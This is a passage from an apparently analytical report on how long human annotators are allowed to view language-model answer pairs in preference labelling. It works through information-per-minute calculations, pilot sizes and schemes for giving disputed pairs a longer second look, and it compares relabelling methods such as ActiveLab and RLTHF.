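Rating annotators also requires them to label some of the same pairs, but not all of them. Stiennon and colleagues drew about 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. They used the answers as a rough measure of quality and showed annotators their disagreements to help them improve. Under a viewing limit, researchers could use such a pool to identify people who need longer to read, as long as it includes pairs whose deciding evidence appears late in the text.

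### How long should each look last?

If new pairs are cheap and errors are random, the best limit is the one that yields the most information per paid minute. For hard pairs, the information in a label is roughly proportional to d′², and the number of labels per hour is proportional to 1/t. The developer should therefore choose the viewing time t that maximises

d′(t)² / t

Suppose accuracy follows Wickelgren's curve, with a delay δ of 20 seconds before annotators learn anything useful and a rate β of 0.1 per second after that. (This β is the rate in Wickelgren's equation, not Xing's measure of attention.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

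exp(β(t − δ)) = 1 + 2βt

The solution is about 42 seconds, whatever the ceiling on accuracy. The table shows what happens at other limits.

| Viewing limit | Share of maximum d′ reached | Information per minute, compared with the best limit |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 18% | 8% |
| 25 seconds | 39% | 33% |
| 30 seconds | 63% | 71% |
| 42 seconds | 89% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | 98% | 85% |
| 120 seconds | 100% | 44% |

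In this illustration, a limit 20 seconds too short loses 92% of the possible information, while one about 20 seconds too long loses only 15% to 20%. A developer who is unsure of the curve is therefore safer with a longer limit. The best limit rises slightly, to about 45 seconds, if annotators take another ten seconds to answer after the material disappears.

A limit that works well for one pair can work badly for another. If the answers are longer and the delay is 40 seconds instead of 20, the best limit is about 67 seconds. Keeping the 42-second limit would give annotators only two useful seconds and yield 6% as much information per minute as the longer limit. Buyers of text comparisons would do better to set the limit by the length of each pair.

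The formula can also lead a developer to choose a bad limit. If most hurried annotators prefer a polished but worse answer, d′ is negative, and squaring it gives consistently wrong labels the same value as consistently right ones. Before calculating information per minute, a developer should rule out any limit at which the majority is wrong on an identifiable group of pairs, such as those with a false claim near the end.

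### Alternatives to one limit for every pair

Developers can measure the curve before they set a limit. A pilot could combine two methods described earlier by randomly assigning time limits to the same pairs and comparing each annotator's timed choices with their own untimed ones.

A small pilot would miss a moderate loss of accuracy. Detecting a fall from 86% to 79% with 90% probability takes about 600 comparisons under each limit. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, but to estimate how far one language model is ahead of another. If the model's win rate in the pilot differs from 50% by δ, the full test needs about 2.63/δ² judgements. In Lee's example, a win rate of 56% in 50 judgements implies a full test of 731 judgements. But 50 judgements leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the pilot is only a rough guide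 even for that purpose.

Even a large pilot can't reveal mistakes that annotators also make without a time limit. The developer would also have to repeat the pilot as the language models change.

Letting annotators submit early saves time without interrupting anyone. Rahbariasl's participants, for example, used less than a third of their 60-second limit on average. Most of the saving comes from easy pairs, which leaves more of the budget for hard ones.

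Letting annotators submit early fails when they feel sure too soon. An annotator who likes the opening of a polished answer may submit before reaching its false claim, and payment per task would encourage this. A minimum viewing time, as in Maddalena's exact-time rule, might help, but it would need to increase with the length of the text, and annotators could still wait without reading.

The developer could also have two annotators take a short view of each pair and pay a third for a long view only when they disagree. Suppose a short view takes 40 seconds and annotators label the pair correctly 80% of the time, while a long view takes 120 seconds and they label it correctly 90% of the time. In the last column, one pair in five is assumed to be misleading, so annotators label it correctly only 30% of the time after a short view but still 90% of the time after a long one.

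| Illustrative use of about 120 seconds per pair | Accuracy, no misleading pairs | Accuracy, one pair in five misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Three short views, majority vote | 90% | 76% |
| Two short views, then a long view if they disagree | 93% | 84% |
| One long view of every pair | 90% | 90% |

A long second look, taken only when two hurried annotators disagree, is the best plan when errors are random. When some pairs are misleading, it does better than a three-person vote but worse than one long view, because both hurried annotators choose the wrong output on 49% of the misleading pairs, and those pairs never get a second look. Some second looks would also go to pairs where the annotators differ only in taste.

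No known experiment has measured the gain from a longer second look at disputed preference pairs, but studies of extra votes give some idea of how well developers can find the labels that need checking. Chen and colleagues collected one label on each of 10,000 examples, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples that the model fitted worst. The average score was 81.6 on offensive language, compared with 81.5 when all 12,000 annotations were spent on single labels, and 59.1 on the sentence task, compared with 58.7. A method that corrected for errors during training, without repeat labels, did slightly better on both.

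Other results are more favourable to relabelling. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) estimates at each step whether another label on an old example would be more informative than a label on a new one. On image and tabular data, this method trained accurate classifiers with far fewer annotations than many standard selection methods. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) also favours checking suspicious labels over random ones, but its theory assumes that errors are rare and independent, which is not true when many hurried annotators make the same mistake.

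Another reason for caution is that, in Lee's analysis, moving judgements towards the most informative types of prompt helps only when a few types supply most of the signal. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the signal was mostly spread across many types, so adaptive allocation would have gained little.

The largest reported reduction in human labeling comes from a method that starts with labels from an AI model. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on those labels and ranked the pairs by how strongly its scores agreed with them. People corrected labels where agreement was weak, and the researchers repeated the process. They matched the quality of full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human work.

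A developer could replace the AI labels with hurried human ones and use the same ranking to decide which pairs annotators should view for longer. But if hurried annotators consistently prefer polished answers, the reward model will learn that preference, and the labels its scores most strongly support will include some of the most important errors. *RLTHF* checks fewer than 0.1% of the data in that part of the ranking, or at most ten pairs in 10,000. If a tenth of the labels there were wrong, ten random checks would still find no errors about a third of the time. Checking 100 pairs at random would almost certainly find some, and would take less than four hours at the longer viewing time.
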